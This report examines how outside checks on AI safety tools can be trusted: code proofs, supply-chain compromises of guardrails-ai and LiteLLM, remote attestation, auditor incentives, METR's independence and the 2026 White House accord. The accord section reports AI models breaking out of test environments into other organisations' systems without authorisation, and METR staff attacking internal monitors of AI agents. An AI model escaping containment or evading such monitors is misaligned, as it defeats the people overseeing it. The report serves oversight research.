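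"Finishes normally" is also a modest property, since a prompt filter that approved every prompt would satisfy it as long as it never crashed. Claude also proved a more demanding property for one compression program in the Linux kernel, that it follows the published standard for the format. The personal site kirancodes.me illustrates how exact such statements are with a theorem that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. This is a strong guarantee against corrupted data, but it does not cover a damaged or hostile file that the program did not compress itself. A useless compressor that left the data unchanged could also satisfy it.

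Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the property to prove and the model of the computer. They describe how the head of Claude Code at Anthropic asked an AI model to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. The work led to 16 sets of code changes that fixed bugs. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it did not establish that the code was correct. Their employer sells formal verification, so it benefits if customers believe they still need specialists. Their point still holds, because a proof checker does not test whether the property is the one users care about.

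Other proofs from the same autumn come closer to software that people rely on. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents proved security guarantees for the library behind the Signal messaging app. The audit firm Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about a complete compiled program on x86, the type of processor in most laptops and servers. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), Zellic gives a practical reason for working on compiled programs. A proof about a compiled program does not depend on the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, whereas a proof about source code holds for the finished program only if the compiler made no mistakes.

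### Two flaws and a malicious release

Even a perfect compiler cannot protect users if someone replaces the finished package. Guardrails-ai, an open-source library that developers use to check the inputs and outputs of language models, has had both flaws in its source code and a package that did not match that code.

| Problem | Versions affected | Location | Could a source audit find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
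| Flaw in reading a settings file, disclosed in September 2024 | 0.2.9 to 0.5.0 | Published source | Yes |
| Flaw in installing add-ons, disclosed in May 2026 | Up to 0.6.7 | Published source | Yes |
| Malicious release on 11 May 2026 | 0.10.1 | Package on PyPI | No |

Because of the first flaw, a developer who opened a settings file from a stranger could end up running the stranger's code. HiddenLayer's *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024) identifies the function responsible and credits a research intern with the discovery. HiddenLayer first contacted the maintainers on 8 July 2024, who released a fix on 17 September.

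The second flaw was in the part of the library that installs validators, which are add-ons that perform particular checks. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026) reports that the installer trusted code supplied by the add-on's publisher. The affected range ends at 0.6.7 and GitLab lists no fixed version, although the maintainers had already released 0.10.0. Users of later versions therefore could not tell from the advisory whether they were safe.

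Both flaws were in code that anyone could read, and both involved how the program handles input from untrusted sources, a standard audit question. An auditor might still have missed them.

The third problem was a malicious version, 0.10.1, which an attacker uploaded on the evening of 11 May 2026 to PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get packages. MITRE's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026) records that researchers spotted it within about two hours and that PyPI then quarantined it. Versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.2 were unaffected. According to *PyPI*, a page from Safety, a company that tracks vulnerable packages, the malicious package differed from the project's real source and ran its code as soon as someone installed or imported it.

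An auditor could have read every line of the real source that afternoon and reported on it accurately without protecting a customer who installed the library that evening. OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, reports that the package stole credentials and used them to spread to other packages. The maintainers found no sign that users' data had left through their own systems, but this is limited reassurance because the malicious code ran on users' machines and could have sent data elsewhere.

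The attack was part of a larger campaign. SafeDep's *Mass Supply Chain Attack Hits TanStack, Mistral AI npm and PyPI Packages* (2026) reports that the attacker also uploaded a malicious version 2.4.6 of Mistral AI's Python library, a version that did not exist in the project's source repository. Anyone who compared the released versions with those in the repository could have noticed this, but people who install software rarely do so.

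### Matching the package to the source

The simplest protection is to fix the version in advance. A customer whose system was set to install guardrails-ai 0.10.0 would not have received 0.10.1. The system can also store a hash of the approved file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and refuse any download that does not match. Trail of Bits tested whether 25 popular package managers, the programs that download and install packages, would detect files altered by an attacker who controlled the package site. All but two left at least some downloads unchecked.

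A hash comparison would not have helped someone who approved 0.10.1 during those two hours, because there was no earlier, clean copy of that version to compare it with. With signed releases, the maker signs each package with a secret key, and customers verify the signature to check where the package came from. A provenance attestation adds a signed record of the system that built the package.

Signatures work only if the attacker cannot use the maker's systems. In the same campaign, the attacker published malicious versions of TanStack, a set of libraries for building websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports that these had valid provenance attestations because the attacker had abused the project's release process. StepSecurity, which analysed the attack, explained that such an attestation confirms which system built a package but not that the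 system was working as intended.

Reproducible builds let others check a package without relying on the maker's systems. The maker removes everything that varies from one build to the next, such as the time of day, so that anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. The auditors of the hypothetical filter could then build version 2.1 from the commit they had read and publish the file's hash. A customer whose package had the same hash would know that it came from the audited code.

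The malicious guardrails-ai package would have failed such a comparison, since it differed from the source. But somebody has to make the comparison before the package is installed, and this package was available for only two hours. Reproducible builds also give no protection if an attacker changes the source itself, because everyone who builds it will get the same malicious package. In that case, an audit of the new source is more useful.

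### Checking software on someone else's server

Many customers use a filter as an online service and never receive a package. Remote attestation lets them check what the server is running. The service runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware designed to keep out even the company that owns the server. The hardware hashes the software as it starts and signs the hash. The customer's device compares this hash with the expected one and sends data only if they match.

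WhatsApp uses this arrangement for AI features such as message summaries, which have to process private messages on Meta's servers. Trail of Bits audited the system before its launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), the firm's listing for the audit, reports 12 weeks of effort and 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. The safetensors audit took two person-weeks and produced ten findings, none rated high. The two systems are too different to compare their code quality by these counts, but the WhatsApp findings are a reason not to assume that secure hardware makes the software on it secure.

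Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that several of the serious flaws undermined the attestation. The hash left out some of the data that the system loaded, so a malicious insider could have changed how the software behaved and customers' devices would still have accepted the attestation. The signed reports also did not show when the hardware had made them. An attacker who broke into one machine once could have kept using its old report to impersonate a secure server.

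Meta fully fixed 16 of the issues before the launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons in the published report. Trail of Bits considered the flaws implementation mistakes that other companies are likely to repeat, and did not think they ruled out the approach.

Attestation also depends on reproducible builds. A matching hash shows the customer that the server is running a particular program, but outsiders can connect the hash to source code only if they can build the same program themselves. Trail of Bits found that Meta had made progress on this but that full reproducibility was still difficult. Until outsiders can reproduce the build, they have to trust Meta about which source code the approved program came from.

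Google has a similar system, Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on sensitive data. NCC Group (2025) audited it and found, among other problems, that differences in timing might expose information that one component was meant to hide. NCC Group reports that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the audit. That is about ten times the effort of the safetensors audit, but the firm still noted limits in its coverage of several components.

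At the time of NCC Group's audit, the service erased everything at the end of each task, and its privacy partly depended on this. In September 2026 Google announced that it would add a lasting memory, with the keys held on users' devices. The earlier audit could not cover this large change. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that Google published results from an independent audit along with the plan, but does not name the auditor. It was probably Trail of Bits, because a list of the firm's work in its *SafeTensors* (2023) includes a September 2026 audit of the same memory feature.

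Google also publishes a tamper-proof record of its server software, and users' devices will be able to check that the software is authentic and unaltered before they send anything. A public record makes it harder for a company to secretly give one user a special version, because that version would either appear in the record or fail the check. The record does not show that the software is free of flaws, so an audit is still needed.

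### Judgements that are not in the code

The filter may still let most attacks through even if auditors have read its source code, the package matches that source, and attestation confirms that the server is running it. The code loads the guard model's weights and performs arithmetic on them, but whether a prompt is judged harmful depends on the weights, which come from training. Reading all the weights of an eight-billion-weight guard model at one per second would take about 250 years and would not help the reader predict which prompts the model would block.

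The maker could retrain the guard model and halve its detection rate without changing the source code. A hash would show that the weights had changed, but not whether they were better or worse. A safe file format doesn't guarantee good detection either. Qwen3Guard-8B missed most of the harmful prompts in Young's new test set, and a safe file format would not have changed that.

Code auditors can still examine how the rest of the program uses the model's output. They can see what score triggers a block, whether the program passes the whole prompt to the model, and what the program does when the model times out. Suppose the guard model catches 99% of the attacks it processes, but times out on 0.5% of prompts, which the program then lets through. About 1.5% of attacks would get past the filter, rather than the 1% the maker claims. A benchmark run on a lightly used machine might never cause a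 time-out, but an auditor could find the rule that lets those prompts through by reading a few lines of code.

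## Who pays, who sets the scope and who may publish

Outside checkers have to be willing to report bad news, whether they attack a prompt filter or read its code. Usually the tool's maker hires them, pays them and decides whether to hire them again, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The best evidence that this arrangement changes what checkers report comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

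### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, and could buy a report for as little as $200–300, well below the cost of taking the measurements. Plants could do this even though auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

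Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that changed these incentives. It covered 473 plants in two regions. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
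- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also took measurements at some plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect checks. Auditors at those plants had reported 7% of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors were making numbers up.

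The table covers all the pollutants. The last row is a calculation from the other figures and assumes that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. If they sometimes did, the true figures would be lower.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | about 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
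| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | at most 66% | at most 92% |

Under the old system, an auditor's approval raised the chance that a reading was within the limit from 56% to at most 66%, so the regulator had good reason to ignore the approval. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so recruiting better firms does not fully explain the improvement.

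Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the worst polluters cut back, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain why accurate reports mainly changed the behaviour of the worst polluters. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above it.

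Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor whose work is not rechecked can take the higher fee without changing how they audit, and a reputation for leniency still attracts clients if auditors are not randomly assigned.

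Gujarat adopted the reform statewide in 2015. According to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, software now assigns the auditors and the price is fixed, so plants still pay but can no longer choose their auditor or negotiate the fee.

### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe auditors in every third-party audit market have poor incentives to tell the truth, but caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. AI differs from pollution control in ways that affect each part of the reform.

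Red-team results are harder to recheck than pollution readings, which a second team can repeat at the same chimney with the same instruments. Two honest red teams can get very different results from the same prompt filter, because the results depend on their skill and choice of attacks. If assessors earned a bonus for agreeing with the recheckers, they would have a reason to stick to well-known attacks, and a team that found something new might lose its bonus. Rechecks would work better on tasks with a right answer, such as rerunning the reported attacks on the same version of the filter or regrading a sample of its responses.

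The AI market is also small. A Gujarat audit team could audit up to 15 plants a year. If a team with 15 plants falsified every report, and each report had a 20% chance of being rechecked, the chance of at least one recheck would be about 96% (1 − 0.8¹⁵). For an AI assessor with three clients, the same rate gives only a 49% chance. Reaching 96% would require rechecking about two-thirds of the assessor's reports.

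Gujarat could also close a plant that refused an audit. The maker of a prompt filter can usually decline a test, so it might leave a scheme that assigned it a strict assessor. Random assignment therefore needs a regulator, an insurer or large customers who will insist on seeing the result.

Reputation might partly substitute for regulation, because red-team firms are few and well known. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation protects quality better in concentrated markets, but they think the 2008 financial crisis shows that reputation is not enough. They cite a comparison of ratings given to the same companies by two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

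### What academic researchers gain and risk

University researchers seldom depend on fees from a tool's maker, but their careers depend on publishing. Journals and conferences favour new results, so breaking a well-known defence is usually easier to publish than confirming that it works. Confirmation can also take years of work, as Olszewski and colleagues found.

These rewards can distort the published record even if every paper in it is correct. Suppose researchers retest 100 defences and find that half work as claimed. If they publish 90% of the failures and 20% of the confirmations, readers will see 45 failures and 10 confirmations, and may conclude that 82% of defences fail. A published attack on a particular tool is still good evidence about that tool, especially if others can run the code.

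Researchers who test a tool often have an incentive to find flaws, while an assessor paid by the tool's maker usually has an incentive to report favorably. Results therefore deserve extra weight when they go against the checker's interest, such as when researchers who tried hard to break the tool confirm that it works, or when a firm paid by the maker writes a damaging report.

Some researchers also work for AI companies. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which broke 12 published defences, had co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Company researchers bring skill and computing power, but they have a conflict of interest when the tool under test belongs to their employer or a rival. Research grants and free model access from a company can create a milder conflict, since the company can withdraw them.

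If a commercial product's terms of service restrict adversarial testing, the company can end a project by closing the accounts of researchers who test without permission, and it may be able to sue them. Even if the company does neither, a cautious university may refuse to approve the study because of the risk. That is one reason researchers such as Young test downloadable guard models rather than commercial ones. A company that grants permission case by case can also favour researchers it expects to be friendly.

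### Repeat business in red-teaming and certification

A red-team firm that wants another contract can please the client without lying. It can agree to a shorter test, leave out an awkward component or rate a serious failure as moderate. An outsider would have trouble objecting to any one of these decisions.

The temptation depends partly on the chance of exposure. An assessor who cared only about money would report honestly if

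qL > G

where G is the future business that a favourable report would bring, q is the chance that someone exposes a misleading report, and L is what the assessor would lose as a result. If G is $100,000 and q is 5%, the loss has to exceed $2 million to deter the assessor. If q is 20%, a loss of more than $500,000 is enough. Professional pride keeps many assessors honest without any such calculation, but the formula shows why secrecy matters. When a report stays private, outsiders can't compare it with the product's later failures, so q is close to zero.

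Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers who share non-public information for an assessment usually do so under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. The developers can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. Brundage's co-authors include staff of AIUC and of the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research, who know such arrangements first-hand but whose employers could gain work if audits became routine.

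Certifiers have a similar incentive to keep their clients, and they also control the criteria. A strict certifier at risk of losing applicants to an easier scheme can relax its own criteria, and few customers would notice.

### METR's conditions for independence

METR, a non-profit that assesses whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, has tried to avoid financial dependence on those developers. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Most of its money comes from foundations and individual donors, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

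METR's rule on employee donations used to be looser. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an earlier post in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. Barnes listed these donations and free access to models among METR's conflicting incentives. METR still relies on significant free use of the companies' models, so even a company that has never paid METR could make its work harder by restricting access.

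METR's right to publish has grown over time. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or responsibility to tell outsiders what it found. METR asked people not to describe that work as an audit. Some later agreements required it to submit reports to the company for approval.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot on better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR then judged whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. The companies saw a draft a week before planned publication but had no right to approve or block the report.

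They did keep other powers, and METR is unusually open about them:

- A company could leave without any public notice at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information.
- It could remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned such redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR wanted to preserve its working relationships, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions.
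- It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions but says that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Its account gives readers good reason to trust what the report contains, but much less reason to draw conclusions from what it leaves out. The companies' right to leave silently is a bigger problem than the redactions, because if those with poor results leave, the published report will cover only those with better ones. All four named companies stayed to the end, but the terms would have allowed a fifth to leave without readers knowing.

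METR took no fees from the companies, but it made these concessions because it needed access to their models and staff. So an assessor can depend on a company that doesn't pay it. Unwelcome results still reach the public. In 2026 METR announced the results of two three-week exercises in which its staff attacked systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

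In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Donations on this scale are hard to reproduce. Donors may pay for scrutiny of the few companies that build the most powerful models, but they are unlikely to fund a test of every prompt filter on the market. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair pay, as in established industries. More evaluators could work on that basis, but if clients both choose and pay them, the conflict of interest that Gujarat tried to remove comes back.

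### AIUC as certifier and insurer

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. Critics see a conflict of interest because AIUC gains from every certificate. Each new holder makes the scheme better known and may buy a policy. If too many applicants fail, AIUC can relax the criteria without asking an outside body. It also helps applicants fix weaknesses before the test, so a failure may reflect badly on its advice.

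AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC bears the losses on agents it certifies. This is a serious argument, since an ordinary certifier collects a fee and may never hear about the damage a bad product causes, while an insurer has to pay for some of it. An insurer can also use its claims records to learn which tests predict damage.

How strong the incentive is depends on how much of the loss AIUC keeps. Insurers often pass part of their risk to other insurers. If certifying a weak agent brings in a profit of F from fees and premiums and adds E to expected claims, and AIUC bears a share r of those claims, then leniency pays whenever

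F > rE

Suppose F is $50,000 and E is $200,000. AIUC would lose $150,000 by certifying the agent if it bore the full cost of claims, but would gain $30,000 if it bore 10%. It would break even if it bore 25%.

Even an insurer that keeps all the risk has limited reasons to be strict. It pays nothing if the certified company has not bought a policy. Policies also have limits and exclusions, and some victims never make a claim, perhaps because they don't know that an AI agent caused the harm. An insurer can also cover a weak agent profitably by charging more. The agent's owner would learn of the weakness from the higher premium, but customers would see the same certificate that a stronger agent gets.

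The founders' reply is therefore strongest for frequent, easily traced losses, such as mistaken refunds. It is weaker for rare disasters, which may happen years after AIUC has earned its revenue from the certificate. AIUC could support its case by publishing how much of the risk it bears and comparing insurance claims from certified agents with those from similar uncertified agents.

### Time, scope and consent in code audits

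The client of a code audit usually buys a fixed number of days and lists the components to examine, and both decisions limit what the auditors can find. If the maker of the prompt filter leaves out the part that installs add-ons, even excellent auditors will miss a flaw like the one in the guardrails-ai installer. They can say in their report that they didn't examine that part, but they need more time and permission to examine it.

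Auditors generally need the client's consent to publish. This is reasonable, because a report may reveal private code or flaws the client hasn't yet fixed. But the requirement also lets a client commission several audits and publish only the most favorable one.

In the earlier example, where auditors find a serious flaw half the time when there is one, a single clean report lowered the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 11%. If the maker secretly orders three independent audits and publishes only a clean report, flawed code has an 88% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.5³). A reader who knew about this practice should lower the chance of a flaw only to about 18%, although the published report might look exactly the same.

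Clients could make it harder to withhold a report by announcing the audit before it starts and naming the firm, the code version and the scope. If no report appeared, customers could ask why. The sponsors of the safetensors audit published the whole report, which many clients would not do.

### LiteLLM and Delve

LiteLLM is a widely used tool that lets developers use more than 100 AI models through one interface. An attack on it in March 2026 coincided with allegations against the company that had handled its security certification. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, LiteLLM's website advertised a SOC 2 Type II report and a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

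On 24 March someone published two malicious versions of LiteLLM's Python package, designed to steal passwords and access keys. They remained available for about 40 minutes. A bug in the malicious code caused a crash that led to their discovery. LiteLLM traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in its release system. An attacker had already compromised Trivy. LiteLLM had not restricted the release system to a known version of the scanner and had stored long-lived release credentials there.

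The allegations concerned Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar checks. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, describes the accuser as a former Delve client who writes under a pseudonym. In the post *Delve*, DeepDelver alleges that the start-up invented evidence of board meetings, tests and procedures, and that it drafted conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper checks.

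*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), an article from the cybersecurity advisory firm IANS, describes an analysis of leaked client reports that found nearly identical text in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 of the Type II reports contained the same auditor's conclusions word for word, including a sentence with a missing word.

Delve denies the allegations. It says independent auditors issue the reports, customers may choose their own auditor, and the allegedly fabricated evidence consisted of standard templates. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak in December but told clients that it did not affect the validity of their reports. On 24 March, the day of the attack on LiteLLM, Delve offered its customers free re-audits and penetration tests.

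The repeated text is suspicious, but auditors often use standard wording, and a shared mistake shows only that the reports came from the same template. DeepDelver's claim that some conclusions existed before the observation period ended is more serious, because nobody can know in January whether a control will work through June. Dated drafts and the auditors' working papers could show whether the claim is true.

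Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, later cut ties with it. UDLAP Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* quotes Delve's chief operating officer confirming the split. Investors can leave because they have found wrongdoing or to avoid bad publicity, so the split does not show which side is right. Villpress, a news site, treated only the split and Delve's denial as confirmed and considered it unresolved whether the alleged shortcuts were real.

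The claim that LiteLLM had a fake certificate and the claim that this is why the attack succeeded need separate evidence.

The first claim is that LiteLLM's certificate was false because the auditors had not done the work it implied. The allegations concern Delve's clients in general, and TechInformed reports no finding that LiteLLM's own documents were false. On 30 March LiteLLM announced that it would seek new certification through another company, Vanta, and look for independent auditors, but a careful company might do this even if it thought the old reports were sound.

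The attack is only weak evidence that the certificate was false. Suppose the chance of a false certificate was 20% beforehand, and proper certification cuts the yearly chance of such an attack from 2% to 1.5%. After an attack, the chance that the certificate was false rises only to 25%, because companies with sound certificates suffer attacks too.

The second claim, that a true certificate would have prevented the attack, is too strong. A true certificate might have helped, because SOC 2 has a criterion on managing suppliers, and a good auditor could have questioned the stored credentials or the unrestricted scanner. But Jeff Brown, an IANS expert, points out that a SOC 2 Type II report was never meant to guarantee security. Honest auditors could have tested a sample of controls, found them in order and never looked at how LiteLLM chose its version of Trivy.

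If DeepDelver is right, the case also shows how a middleman can worsen the conflict between auditor and client. IANS reports an allegation, which Delve disputes, that Delve steered most customers towards a small group of audit firms. Those firms would have to please both the middleman and the client. IANS therefore advises customers to ask whether an auditor has a business relationship with the compliance company, and whether the auditor designed and carried out its own tests.

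### Remedies and their costs

Random assignment addresses the conflict of interest most directly, because an assessor gains little from pleasing a client that cannot choose it again. But it matches assessors to products less well. A firm that specialises in biological misuse should not have to audit a sandbox, so the organisers could draw lots among firms with the right skills. Where only two firms qualify, however, each will still expect frequent work from the same clients. A new assessor also needs time to learn a complicated system, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases.

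Pooled payment works only if the fee covers the cost of a full audit. In Gujarat, the average price under the old system was well below the researchers' estimate of that cost, so auditors had a reason to skip measurements. A flat fee for all AI safety tools would pay too much for auditing a simple filter and too little for auditing a large agent system. The organisers would need several fixed rates, and makers would argue for the lowest.

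Rechecks are expensive because they repeat skilled work. If a recheck costs as much as the original assessment, rechecking 20% of the work adds a fifth to the bill. A small market needs a higher recheck rate, which would add much more. Gujarat's scheme seems to have been worth the money. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate costs of $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. A similar estimate for AI would be harder to make, because nobody has a reliable figure for the cost of the failures that an honest report prevents.

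Disclosure is much cheaper. A red-team or audit report could state who chose the assessor, who paid, what the client excluded, whether the client could block publication and how many earlier reports remain private. METR's account of its pilot shows that an assessor can publish such details without revealing a company's secrets. But disclosure doesn't change the incentives, and customers have to know how to use the information.

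Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. This would stop auditors from going easy on a company that might soon hire them. It would also keep some skilled people from doing work they are good at, which is a serious drawback while the profession is small.

They also want legal protection for researchers and auditors who test AI systems in good faith and follow established practice. This would help most with closed products, where terms of service now deter outsiders. But a company often can't tell an honest tester from an attacker by looking at the prompts. Testers could register beforehand, but then the company might recognise their accounts and treat them differently. To avoid this, an outside body could hold the register and reveal a tester's identity only if a dispute arose.

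That body could also audit the audit firms' work. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. It would need to inspect private reports and repeat some of the tests, so it would compete with audit firms for experts. It could also grow too close to the firms it oversees. Duflo and colleagues have a similar worry that in Gujarat, the people who repeat the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

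The American board is also a warning that such reforms are usually limited. Congress created it in 2002 and gave it the power to decide who may audit, to investigate and to set fines. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors periodically. Congress did not adopt the idea, and American companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

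## What official commitments and assurance levels require, and how the checks combine

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six AI companies promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that outsiders would assess their safety controls. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft also develops its own models but did not sign, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

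### What the six companies promised

The accord is less than 400 words long. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its main terms. Each company agreed to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in computer security, biology and chemistry, and that keep the models from hacking other systems
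- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent "external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The wording on hacking followed several accidents. Mascellino writes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents. An assessor who examines how a company contains its models during tests is therefore checking a kind of sandbox, though the accord doesn't mention safety tools by name.

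The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, told AFP that the audit is the most powerful part of the text but will not stop incidents. Barbry also thought that companies cannot simply ignore a voluntary code while calls for regulation are growing. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law later might make sense. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the president also spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the effort.

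### The deadlines

The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the companies, and the White House published the first deadlines. SpaceX represented xAI, which it now owns. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Create an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
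| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and its board committee could review compliance in January before the auditor has found anything. The auditor may also start work before the company has any minimum standards to audit against.

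The auditor's job has also become less clear. Under the accord, an outsider assesses whether the controls operate as intended. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which is a different task. If a company intends its filter to catch 60% of attacks and it does, the filter is operating as intended, but the model behind it may still be unsafe.

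### Which checks would count

Any of the three checks could satisfy the accord if an independent outsider carried it out for the company. A red-team assessment is the most natural fit, because attacking a filter or sandbox directly tests whether it works. A code audit would cover software controls, though it could not show how well a guard model classifies prompts. A university group's retest of a signatory's filter would probably not count if the group acted on its own initiative, since the accord requires the company to work with the assessor. The same researchers' work could count if the company hired them to rerun its internal tests.

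The accord sets no minimum for the assessor's access, the length of the assessment or the number of models covered, and it does not require anyone to publish the result. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can still decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the related criticism that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work.

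Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells assessments of this kind, as the article discloses, and audits against AIUC-1. Stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring it business. Desai is still correct about the missing definitions, as anyone can confirm by reading the accord. The proposed remedy deserves more caution, because rules that favour established audit firms could exclude small groups that are better at attacking models. Desai accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other may lack.

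### European and state rules

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The July 2025 text is more specific than the accord. Signatories should have qualified independent evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks. A company can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer, or if the company has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. Evaluators under the code test the model itself, whereas an assessor under the accord could examine only the company's controls.

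Duball reports that American states have concentrated on narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues find that the risks they want auditors to examine largely match those in these two laws and in the European rules. But a law can address a risk without requiring an outside audit, for example by making companies publish their safety plans.

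AFP reports that more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, issued a declaration on 21 September asking for tests and outside reviews of the leading models to become compulsory. The United States, the UK, China, Russia and France did not sign it.

### Four levels of assurance

A company could satisfy the accord with a two-week test or a two-year investigation. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would let readers tell the two apart. The levels express how confident an auditor can be in conclusions about a company's safety and security. At each higher level, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

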